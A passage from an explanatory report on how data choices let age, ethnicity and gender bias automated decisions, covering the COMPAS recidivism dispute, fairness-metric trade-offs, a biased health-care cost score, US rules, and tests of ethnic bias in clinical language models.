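# Preventing AI decisions biased by age, ethnicity or gender: data choices and technical standards

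## How data carry age, ethnicity and gender into decisions

Algorithmic discrimination is unequal treatment on grounds such as age, ethnicity or gender that results from a computer system scoring, ranking or flagging people. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and some American courts consult them before releasing or sentencing a defendant. Age, ethnicity and gender are protected attributes, which means the law forbids or limits unequal treatment based on them. A system can put a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody entered the attribute or wanted the result. The cause is usually in the data: what the developers fed into the system, what they told it to predict, and which people their records describe.

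### From past records to a decision

Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program works out a rule, called a model, from past examples instead of following one that a person wrote. Each example has features, which are facts available at the time of the decision, such as income or previous convictions. It also has a target, which is the outcome the developers want to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. During training, the program adjusts the model until its outputs for the past cases are as close as possible to the recorded targets. The finished model uses a new person's features to calculate a score.

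Decision-makers then usually apply a threshold to the score. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, express this as a rule to take the adverse action when s(x) ≥ t, where x is the person's features, s(x) is the score and t is the threshold. Choosing t is a policy decision. If a society values preventing one crime twice as much as avoiding one detention, they calculate, it should detain defendants whose chance of offending is at least 50%.

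Much of the research on fairness grew out of one product, Northpointe's COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. It uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce a score from one to ten. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), a regression model combines information on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency.

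A protected attribute can enter a system of this kind at five points, the most obvious of which is the input. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a ruling on COMPAS, quotes the state's corrections department as explaining that an offender who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision, will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years. Among those of the same ethnicity, gender, charge level and number of prior offences, being ten years younger multiplied the odds of a mistaken high-risk label by about 2.2.

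An attribute can also enter a decision through a proxy, an input that carries information about it. A postcode often indicates a person's ethnicity, a first name their gender, and a graduation year their age. In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) found that adding neighbourhood data to predictions about defendants in Broward County improved accuracy only negligibly. The added data substantially widened the gaps between ethnic groups, both in risk scores and in the share of harmless people rated dangerous.

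Bias can also enter, less visibly, through the target, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict. Developers can train a model only on recorded outcomes, and the records may be less accurate for one group than for another, a fault known as label bias. COMPAS is meant to predict reoffending, but *Measurement and Fairness* points out that its documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". An arrest depends on the police as well as on the offender. In the United States, members of ethnic minorities who commit drug crimes are substantially more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same crimes, so a model that predicts arrests accurately will overstate how often minorities offend. Corbett-Davies and Goel think label bias may be the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, because arrests and convictions are often the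 only outcomes that can be observed.

Sampling bias occurs when the people in the training records differ from the people on whom an organisation uses the model. Researchers built the Ohio Risk Assessment System on 452 defendants from Ohio, and jurisdictions across the country adopted it. Developers trained a later tool, the Public Safety Assessment, on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. A larger sample helps but does not eliminate sampling bias, because courts often adopt such tools as part of a bail reform, and the reform itself changes which defendants come before the judge.

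Last, a sound score can do harm through the way people use it. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff plan treatment and supervision, but judges later used it in sentencing, which has other purposes. Use can also feed back into the data. If police send patrols where their records show the most crime, they will record more crime there, and the next model will learn from those records.

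### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two forms of discrimination that EU law recognises. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule or practice that puts people who share a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Models that work through proxies mostly raise the question of indirect discrimination. The EU definition covers a disadvantage that a practice *would* produce, so an auditor can look for one before the system goes into service.

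The leading case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The power company required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal, regardless of the company's motive. The company could lawfully have kept the requirement if the diploma had been necessary for the work, however unequal the effect.

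A gap between groups is therefore evidence, but a court still has to judge whether it amounts to discrimination. Under the EU's directive on racial equality, a statistical disparity can be enough to shift the burden of proof to the organisation, which must then show that it treated people equally. Grazioso and colleagues also distinguish protected grounds from the "special categories" of personal data that EU data protection law guards most strictly. The special categories include ethnic origin and health but not age or sex, although discrimination law protects both.

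Some uses of age and gender are lawful. EU law permits direct discrimination where a statute expressly provides an exception. A state may set a minimum age for buying alcohol, for instance. But in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that set the age for buying weak beer at 21 for men and 18 for women. The Court considered Oklahoma's statistics on young men's drinking too loose a generalisation to justify the difference.

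### What happens when developers delete the attribute

The simplest remedy is to remove age, ethnicity and gender from the data. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. Corbett-Davies and Goel use the legal scholars' term, anti-classification, and define it as requiring that two people with the same unprotected features receive the same decision.

Deleting a protected attribute from the data does not prevent bias when other data act as proxies for it. Suppose that an employer's managers used to pass over older applicants, and that a developer trains a model on their decisions after deleting dates of birth. Graduation years still predict whom the managers invited, so the model learns to use them and continues to reject older people. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the deletion of protected attributes naive for this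 reason. People also discriminated through proxies before computers. Until the 1960s, officials in the United States used literacy tests, which did not mention race, to keep African Americans from voting.

Developers could try to delete the proxies too. In Broward County, leaving out the neighbourhood would have barely reduced accuracy. But almost every feature in common use correlates to some degree with a protected attribute, and some are legitimate grounds for a decision, as education is in much hiring. There is also no agreed test for what counts as a proxy. Legal definitions tend to depend on whether the decision maker intended the feature as a stand-in, which is little help when a model learned to use the feature in training.

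Deleting data on ethnicity also makes it harder to compare decisions by ethnicity. An organisation that holds none must either collect the data or, as some lenders do, estimate ethnicity from names and addresses.

Even without proxies, leaving out an attribute can make a score wrong about the group that the deletion should protect. In many American jurisdictions, women reoffend less often than men of similar age with similar criminal histories and drug use. A model that leaves out gender averages the two and so overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this effect in data from Broward County, where the COMPAS score was gender-neutral. Among people with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Across the whole range of scores, women reoffended about as often as men who scored about two points lower. A judge who detained everyone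 with a score of six or more would therefore detain women with a seven but release men with a five, who were about as likely to reoffend.

A regression that Chouldechova ran to study ethnicity provides further evidence from the same county. Among people who did not reoffend, women's odds of being labelled high-risk were about a third higher than men's, with ethnicity, age, priors and charge held constant.

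Knowing a person's group can also help a model correct for faulty features. If a white and a black defendant have sold drugs equally often, the black defendant probably has more drug arrests on file, and a model that counts arrests without regard to ethnicity will rate him the greater risk. A model with access to ethnicity can learn that a past drug arrest is weaker evidence of risk for black defendants. This correction works only if the outcome the model is trained to predict is measured accurately. If that outcome is itself a count of arrests, a model with access to ethnicity will learn the bias of the police more exactly.

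In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court ruled on the use of gender in COMPAS, Northpointe's risk-assessment software. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge cited the rating among the reasons for refusing probation. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check the score's accuracy. He argued that this violated his right to due process, as did the score's reliance on group data and its use of gender. Nobody in the case could say exactly how the software used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that its corrections department gave men and women the same assessment, then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender.

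The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It reasoned that a tool that did not differentiate between men and women would misclassify both, so using gender "promotes accuracy" and benefits defendants as well as the justice system. The court added that Loomis had not proved that the trial court relied on gender. He had not brought a claim under the equal protection clause, the basis of *Craig v. Boren*, so the court did not decide whether the tool's use of gender violates that clause.

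The court's argument fits Loomis's account of the software better than it fits the state's. A model that uses gender as a predictor can lower women's scores to match their lower risk. Norming instead ranks a woman against other women. If women as a group reoffend less, a woman in the seventh decile of women will usually be a lower risk than a man in the seventh decile of men, so the same score still means different probabilities of reoffending. The judges accepted that using gender improved accuracy without knowing which procedure the software used.

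The Wisconsin Supreme Court restricted how judges could use COMPAS risk scores. Judges could not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it could not be the determining factor in whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community. They had to give independent reasons for their sentences. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score had to carry written warnings, including that the method was secret, that no study had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk.

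The case against deleting gender from models that predict crime is strong, because the difference in risk between men and women is large and well documented. The statistical argument for keeping ethnicity has the same form, but biased arrest records complicate it, and American courts treat any explicit use of race by government as suspect. When an attribute adds nothing to a model's accuracy, developers can drop it from the model, but they still need to keep it on file to check how the model treats each group.

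### Measures from one table of outcomes

To compare groups, an auditor counts how many people in each group the system flagged and how many turned out to have the outcome it tries to predict. The invented figures below describe a bank that refuses a loan to anyone its model flags as likely to default. To fill in every cell, the example assumes the bank could learn whether refused applicants would have defaulted.

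| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default, flagged (true positives) | 300 | 120 |
| Would default, not flagged (false negatives) | 200 | 80 |
| Would repay, flagged (false positives) | 75 | 30 |
| Would repay, not flagged (true negatives) | 425 | 770 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 62.5% | 85% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
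| False positive rate (FPR) | 15% | 3.75% |
| Precision (PPV) | 80% | 80% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, which is 500 of 1,000 in Group A and 200 of 1,000 in Group B. The selection rate is the share that receives the favourable decision, which in this example is the loan. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For Group A, it is 62.5%/85%, or about 0.74.

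Under the four-fifths rule for hiring in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer invites 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants to an interview. The impact ratio for women is 21/30 = 0.70, below the threshold of 0.8. The employer would have had to invite at least 24% of the women to meet it. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group but not age. The guidelines that contain it may be removed from federal regulations, though Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) predicts that liability for disparate impact will outlast them.

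The impact ratio is easy to misread. Ferrara warns that fixed thresholds produce false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. If an employer invites three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, and one more invitation to a woman would make it 1. If another employer invites 30% of 100,000 men and 25% of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.83 and the employer passes, although 5,000 more women would have been interviewed at the men's rate. The ratio also depends on whether one counts passes or failures. If 98% of one group and 96% of another pass a check, the ratio for passing is 0.98, but the second group fails twice as often.

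Error rates, unlike selection rates, take into account who would have repaid. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags, which is 75 of the 500 good borrowers in Group A and 30 of the 800 in Group B. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. The true positive rate is the share of those same people whom it catches, so the false negative and true positive rates add up to 100%.

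Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really have the outcome, and here it is 80% in both groups. Statisticians call equal precision across groups predictive parity. Calibration is a stronger property, which requires that any given score correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every group. The bank's model has only two scores, flagged and not flagged. It meets this requirement for flagged applicants, but among those it did not flag, 32% of Group A would default compared with only about 9% of Group B, so the model as a whole is not calibrated.

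Calibrated scores can still discriminate. If a bank scores applicants only by postcode, and black and white residents of each postcode are equally likely to default, its scores are calibrated. But if black applicants mostly live in postcodes with high default rates, the bank can refuse nearly all of them, including those whose income and credit history would show they are creditworthy. Corbett-Davies and Goel use this example to show how redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood, could pass a calibration test.

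### Why the measures conflict

This became a public dispute after the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), which compared COMPAS scores from Broward County with whether the defendants reoffended over the following two years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the main figures, for 7,214 defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a high-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk label. Northpointe answered that among people with a high-risk label, similar shares of both groups went on to reoffend. Both had their figures right, but ProPublica was comparing error rates and Northpointe was comparing precision.

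A short calculation shows why the two sides could not both get what they asked for. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model catches TPR × p × N true positives. If a share PPV of flagged people are true positives, there must be (1−PPV)/PPV false positives for each of them. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1−p) × N people without the outcome gives

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR.

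In the bank's table, PPV is 0.8 and TPR is 0.6 in both groups, so the last two factors multiply to 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. For Group A, p/(1−p) is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the false positive rate is 15%. For Group B, it is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the rate is 3.75%. The difference in base rates alone makes a good borrower in Group A four times as likely to be wrongly denied a loan, even though the model is equally precise in both groups and catches the same share of defaulters.

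Chouldechova derived this relation and concluded that where base rates differ, a tool with equal precision across groups cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. For white defendants, precision was 59.1% and the true positive rate was about 52%, so the formula gives a false positive rate of 23%, close to the one ProPublica reported. Raising only the base rate to 51% would increase the false positive rate to 38%. The rate for black defendants was higher still, at 44.9%, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of those who reoffended, 72% compared with 52% for white defendants.

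The bank could close the gap in false positive rates by lowering Group A's rate to 3.75% while keeping precision at 80%, but it would then catch only 15% of that group's defaulters and miss 425 of 500. It could not raise Group B's rate to 15% at the same precision, because the true positive rate would have to be 240%. It could raise Group B's rate by letting precision in that group fall to 50%, which would mean refusing 120 good borrowers instead of 30. The error rates would then match, but 90 more people in Group B would be refused loans they would have repaid, and nobody in Group A would benefit.

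For COMPAS, Chouldechova estimated that matching black defendants' false positive rate to white defendants' while keeping precision equal would mean missing around 70% of black reoffenders. The paper suggests that it may be better in some cases to give up equal precision, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. Different cut-offs have a legal drawback, because two people with the same score would be treated differently because of their ethnicity.

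In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that a score expressing a probability, instead of a yes or no, can meet three fairness conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same base rate. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not.

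Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it, each assumed to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p × y + (1−p) × x = p, and therefore x = p/(1−p) × (1−y). If the groups have different values of p, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means prediction is perfect. If the values of p are equal, even a useless score that gives everybody the base rate meets all three conditions. The formula for false positives has the same two exceptions. The false positive rate is zero in every group when precision is perfect, and it no longer differs between groups when base rates are equal.

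Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can meet the three conditions even approximately only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it covers a judge's own estimates of risk as well as those made by software.

Mathematics alone cannot determine which measure to give up. Corbett-Davies and Goel would give up equal error rates, arguing that these rates depend on how risk is spread within a group and can change for reasons unrelated to fair treatment. Suppose that prosecutors begin to charge many black people with minor drug offences, and judges release them because they pose little danger. The false positive rate for black defendants falls because it is calculated as a share of those who do not reoffend, and that group has grown. Yet the new policy has hurt black communities. The two researchers also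 found that they could equalise the rates in Broward County by making the scores of black defendants less accurate. For predictions of violent crime, a randomly chosen black reoffender originally had a 76% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen black non-reoffender. When they blurred the scores enough to equalise the rates, this chance fell to 57%, where 50% is pure luck.

Although these are good reasons not to use equal error rates as a design target, the rates still matter to the people concerned. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label brings a longer sentence, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate serve more time on average than those in the other group. The extra time equals the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the two sentences. If a low score meant no custody and a high score meant twelve months, ProPublica's figures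 would imply that black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who did not. Part of the gap reflected age, criminal record and other differences between the groups, but after adjusting for these, non-reoffending black defendants still had 1.72 times the odds of a high-risk label.

### Doubts about the base rates

All of this assumes that the recorded base rates are correct. If they are wrong, the conflict may come partly from errors in the records. Some of the error in Broward County came from how the journalists assembled their data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that their mistake put the two-year recidivism rate at 45.1%, when a corrected count gave 36.2%. The mistake affects precision, the measure Northpointe relied on, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates ProPublica relied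 on. Precision could be lower in both groups and still be equal.

The harder problem is that the data miss reoffending that goes undetected. American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI statistics cited by Chouldechova. Many people recorded as not reoffending may therefore have offended without getting caught. If the chance of getting caught differs between groups, that difference distorts every measure in the table.

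If 300 people offend in each of two groups of 1,000, and the police arrest 80% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other, the recorded offending rates will be 24% and 15%. A score perfectly calibrated to these records will rate the first group as more dangerous on average, though both offend equally often. With data on true outcomes, the rates would be equal, and a score could in principle be calibrated and have equal error rates for both groups. An audit that uses arrest data cannot detect the mistake, because it checks the score against the same faulty records that produced it.

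How much of the gap in arrest rates between black and white defendants comes from biased policing depends on the crime. For violent offences, the ethnic make-up of the people police arrest roughly matches what victims report and what offenders admit in surveys, and Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that these arrests may not suffer from substantial racial bias. In Broward County, 21% of black and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence, and they take the difference to reflect a real difference in risk, itself a product of past social and economic discrimination. No similar evidence supports using drug arrests to measure offending. The score that ProPublica and Northpointe argued over counted any new misdemeanour or felony arrest, so its base rates of 51% for black and 39% for white defendants probably contain more error from biased policing than the figures for violence.

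## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness

Hospitals hold bills, diagnoses and laboratory results for the same patients, so an auditor can check a health score against several records of how a patient fared, whereas auditors of a crime score usually have only arrest records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) checked a commercial score in this way against patient records. The score helps American health systems decide who gets extra care, and the study has become the standard example of label bias.

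### The score and the patients

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers examined one of the largest tools, but they did not name it or its developer, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported.

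The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. It automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor received information from the records and a prompt to consider enrolment.

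Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. They linked the scores to the patients' bills, diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings from the year after each prediction. They also knew the model's inputs and the outcome it was trained to predict. Outsiders rarely learn these details about commercial software, and without them the researchers could have shown a disparity but not its cause.

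### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of the score, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points, which earlier research associates with a 30% difference in mortality.

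The researchers simulated closing this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably fall well short of that figure. The simulation used illnesses recorded after the prediction, which would not have been available to a model, and it gave no places to sick white patients below the cut-off.

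Comparing selection rates, as the four-fifths rule does, would have missed the disadvantage to black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to clear it. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, and their higher selection rate did not make up for that difference.

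### Why an accurate model ranked patients wrongly

The developers had trained the model to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

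The score was therefore well calibrated for cost but not for illness, because black patients received less care for the same level of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

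Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty plays a part, since poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time away from work and children. They also point to distrust and to doctors' biases. In a trial they cite, black patients randomly assigned to a black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white one.

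More accurate cost predictions would not have helped. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition in Group A but only $1,000 on each in Group B, whose members have more trouble getting appointments. One Group A patient has four conditions and will cost $8,000, and another has three and will cost $6,000. A Group B patient has five conditions and will cost $5,000. If the programme has two places and fills them by predicted cost, both will go to the Group A patients even if every prediction is exact, and the Group B patient, who is the sickest, will be left out.

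If the health system spends c dollars per condition on a group, a patient in that group with n conditions costs c × n, and a predicted cost of s dollars corresponds to s/c conditions. If it spends $2,000 per condition on Group A and $1,000 on Group B, a cut-off of $6,000 means that patients in Group A qualify with three conditions, while patients in Group B need six. At a given cut-off, this gap depends only on how much the health system spends per condition on each group, so a larger sample or a better algorithm would not change it. Withholding the patient's group from the model would not help either, because past bills already reflect who receives less care.

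### What happened when the target changed

Total cost is a doubtful target even for a health system that cares only about its budget, because care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Cost was still an understandable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries also compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

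The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, again leaving out race. They used the same procedure for all three but gave each a different outcome to predict: total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of active chronic conditions. The table covers patients held back from training and shows what share of each outcome the 3% with the highest scores accounted for.

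| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the black share of the top group. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, but more of its chronic illness and almost as much of its avoidable cost. Predicting avoidable cost produced a black share between the other two, which suggests that a health system could reduce the disparity considerably and still use a financial target.

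Doctors made many of the final decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% when the researchers picked patients at random from those with similar scores. The difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the black share to 26.9%.

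The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The new version was tested on past data and was not yet in use when the study appeared.

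*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) found the same bias in models trained on expenses from a nationally representative survey, so the problem was not limited to one hospital or vendor.

### How to audit a target

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turns the study into a procedure for organisations that use such software. Its main steps are:

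1. Ask which decision the score informs, and write down the ideal target for that decision. For care management, this is a need for care that extra help could meet.
2. Find out which recorded variable the model actually predicts. In the playbook's worked example, the manager in charge knows only that the software predicts "risk", and the answer turns up in the developer's promotional material.
3. Sort people by score into percentiles or tenths. For each protected group, plot the average of the ideal target in every band, with confidence intervals, and test the difference at the cut-off. If one group's line is higher, its members need more help than others with the same score.
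4. Retrain the model on a variable closer to the ideal target and draw the chart again. If nothing improves, suspend the model or stop using it.

Somebody has to decide what the score should predict before software can test whether it does, so an accuracy check cannot replace that first step.

The playbook gives other examples of mismatched targets. Clinics, for instance, use models that predict missed appointments, although they want to know who will choose not to come. Patients who lack transport also miss appointments, and the model does not distinguish them from patients who choose not to come. The playbook also draws a parallel with *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that required recruits to meet a minimum height and weight. The job required strength, but the prisons used body size as a proxy instead of testing strength directly,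 and so excluded women.

Which outcome to compare depends on the harm a mistake would do. An audit at one large medical centre examined the Emergency Severity Index, which partly ranks emergency patients by the resources a nurse expects them to use. Doctors and nurses first listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss. The index caught these conditions much more often in white patients than in black patients. The audit focused on false negatives because an unnecessary first examination does little harm, while a missed emergency can be fatal. In care management, giving a place to the wrong patient takes it from someone else, so comparing need among patients with equal scores matters more.

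An audit of this kind may not need much data. The 2025 study *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method based on how readily a model learns the recorded outcomes of each group. The researchers applied it to 1,024 patients, half black and half white, to choose between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as the prediction target. They report that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased target. The 2019 study had compared the same three targets, so the researchers already knew which answer to expect.

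### Patients without a diagnosis

Chronic conditions are also an imperfect record of illness, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed. The same barriers that reduce black patients' bills can keep their illnesses out of the records. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses diabetes as an example. Scores trained on doctors' diagnoses understated the risk for every group, but most severely for black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The review *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that doctors' judgement also affects the records.

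The playbook acknowledges this but argues that diagnoses and laboratory values contain far less bias than costs do. It recommends comparing the score with as many different measures of health as possible. Agreement between measures is reassuring only if their errors have different causes. Blood tests do not depend on a doctor's opinion, but hospitals have results only for patients who came in. Physical measurements can also be biased. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, are less accurate for black patients.

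The objection weakens the remedy more than the finding. If black patients were less likely to have their illnesses diagnosed, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than one condition, and the case against the cost score is stronger. But a model trained on diagnoses would still understate their needs, so the 26.7% in the table may be too low. Dutch fraud checks have a similar problem, because investigators can record fraud only among the people they choose to investigate.

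Sometimes a developer has no better target than cost. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) examines the care-management problem under this constraint. The researchers trained simple and complex models to predict future costs, then tested how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. They concluded that leaving out some inputs can make such a model more accurate about need and more equitable. An input may improve a prediction of cost because it reflects how easily a patient gets care, which can mislead the model about illness. This result qualifies the playbook's advice to focus on the target instead of the inputs.

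### Race adjustments in clinical formulas

Unlike the cost score, some medical formulas have explicitly used race. Doctors use a laboratory test to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, and for years the standard formula adjusted the estimate for black patients. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* explains that the adjustment made black patients' kidneys appear healthier than those of otherwise similar white patients, which could delay or prevent a transplant. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula without race, and American laboratories have widely adopted it.

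Removing race is not always the right correction. The playbook would allow a model to use race if the target is sound and race improves the prediction. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same argument about gender and reoffending. Researchers can settle the matter for kidney formulas by measuring kidney function directly in a laboratory, though this is laborious, and comparing each formula's errors by group. They would still need to do this for a race-free formula because, as *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) notes, the other inputs to clinical risk assessments often correlate with race.

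### US rules on biased decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Organisations subject to the rule must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use clinical algorithms, as ADA News' *New federal rules on nondiscrimination in health care* reported.

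The duty was still in force in mid-2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include § 92.210, the provision on decision tools.

A change to another law may weaken it. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes, and HHS used to enforce it against both intentional discrimination and practices with unequal effects, known as disparate impact. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, arguing that it went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to balance their numbers by race. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence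 of intentional discrimination.

LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) stresses that the change applies only to Title VI. Individuals had been unable to sue over disparate impact under that law since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, leaving only federal enforcement. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI. It is therefore uncertain how far the rule on decision tools still covers unintended disparities like the one produced by the cost score, which left out race and had a plausible business reason for its target.

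### Bias in clinical language models

Hospitals now also use large language models, which generate text, to draft records and suggest diagnoses. These models have no single target, such as cost, that an auditor could examine. Researchers can instead change the patient's ethnicity in a case description and compare the model's answers.

Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro this way. They took ten real emergency cases, described each patient in turn as black, white, Hispanic or Asian, and asked each model for a ranked list of diagnoses ten times per version. They checked where the three diagnoses that experts considered most important appeared in each list. Grok 3 produced eight statistically significant differences between ethnic groups, Llama 3.3 four and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 produced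 none, although ten answers per version are too few to rule out small differences.

The researchers asked all five models to invent 100 cases of each of ten diseases, following the real distribution of ethnic groups among people with the disease. Every model departed significantly from that distribution for every disease. Doctors who taught with such cases would give students a false picture of who gets which illness.

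The researchers also gave DeepSeek V3 web search and a library of real cases with expert diagnoses, and most of its scores on the diagnosis task improved slightly. Their instructions gave the library 90% of the weight in the final answer, so the improvement may come more from the experts' diagnoses than from any change in how the model treats ethnicity. Newer models have since replaced all five, and hospitals would need to repeat the test on the ones they use.

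## Face recognition and the people missing from its data

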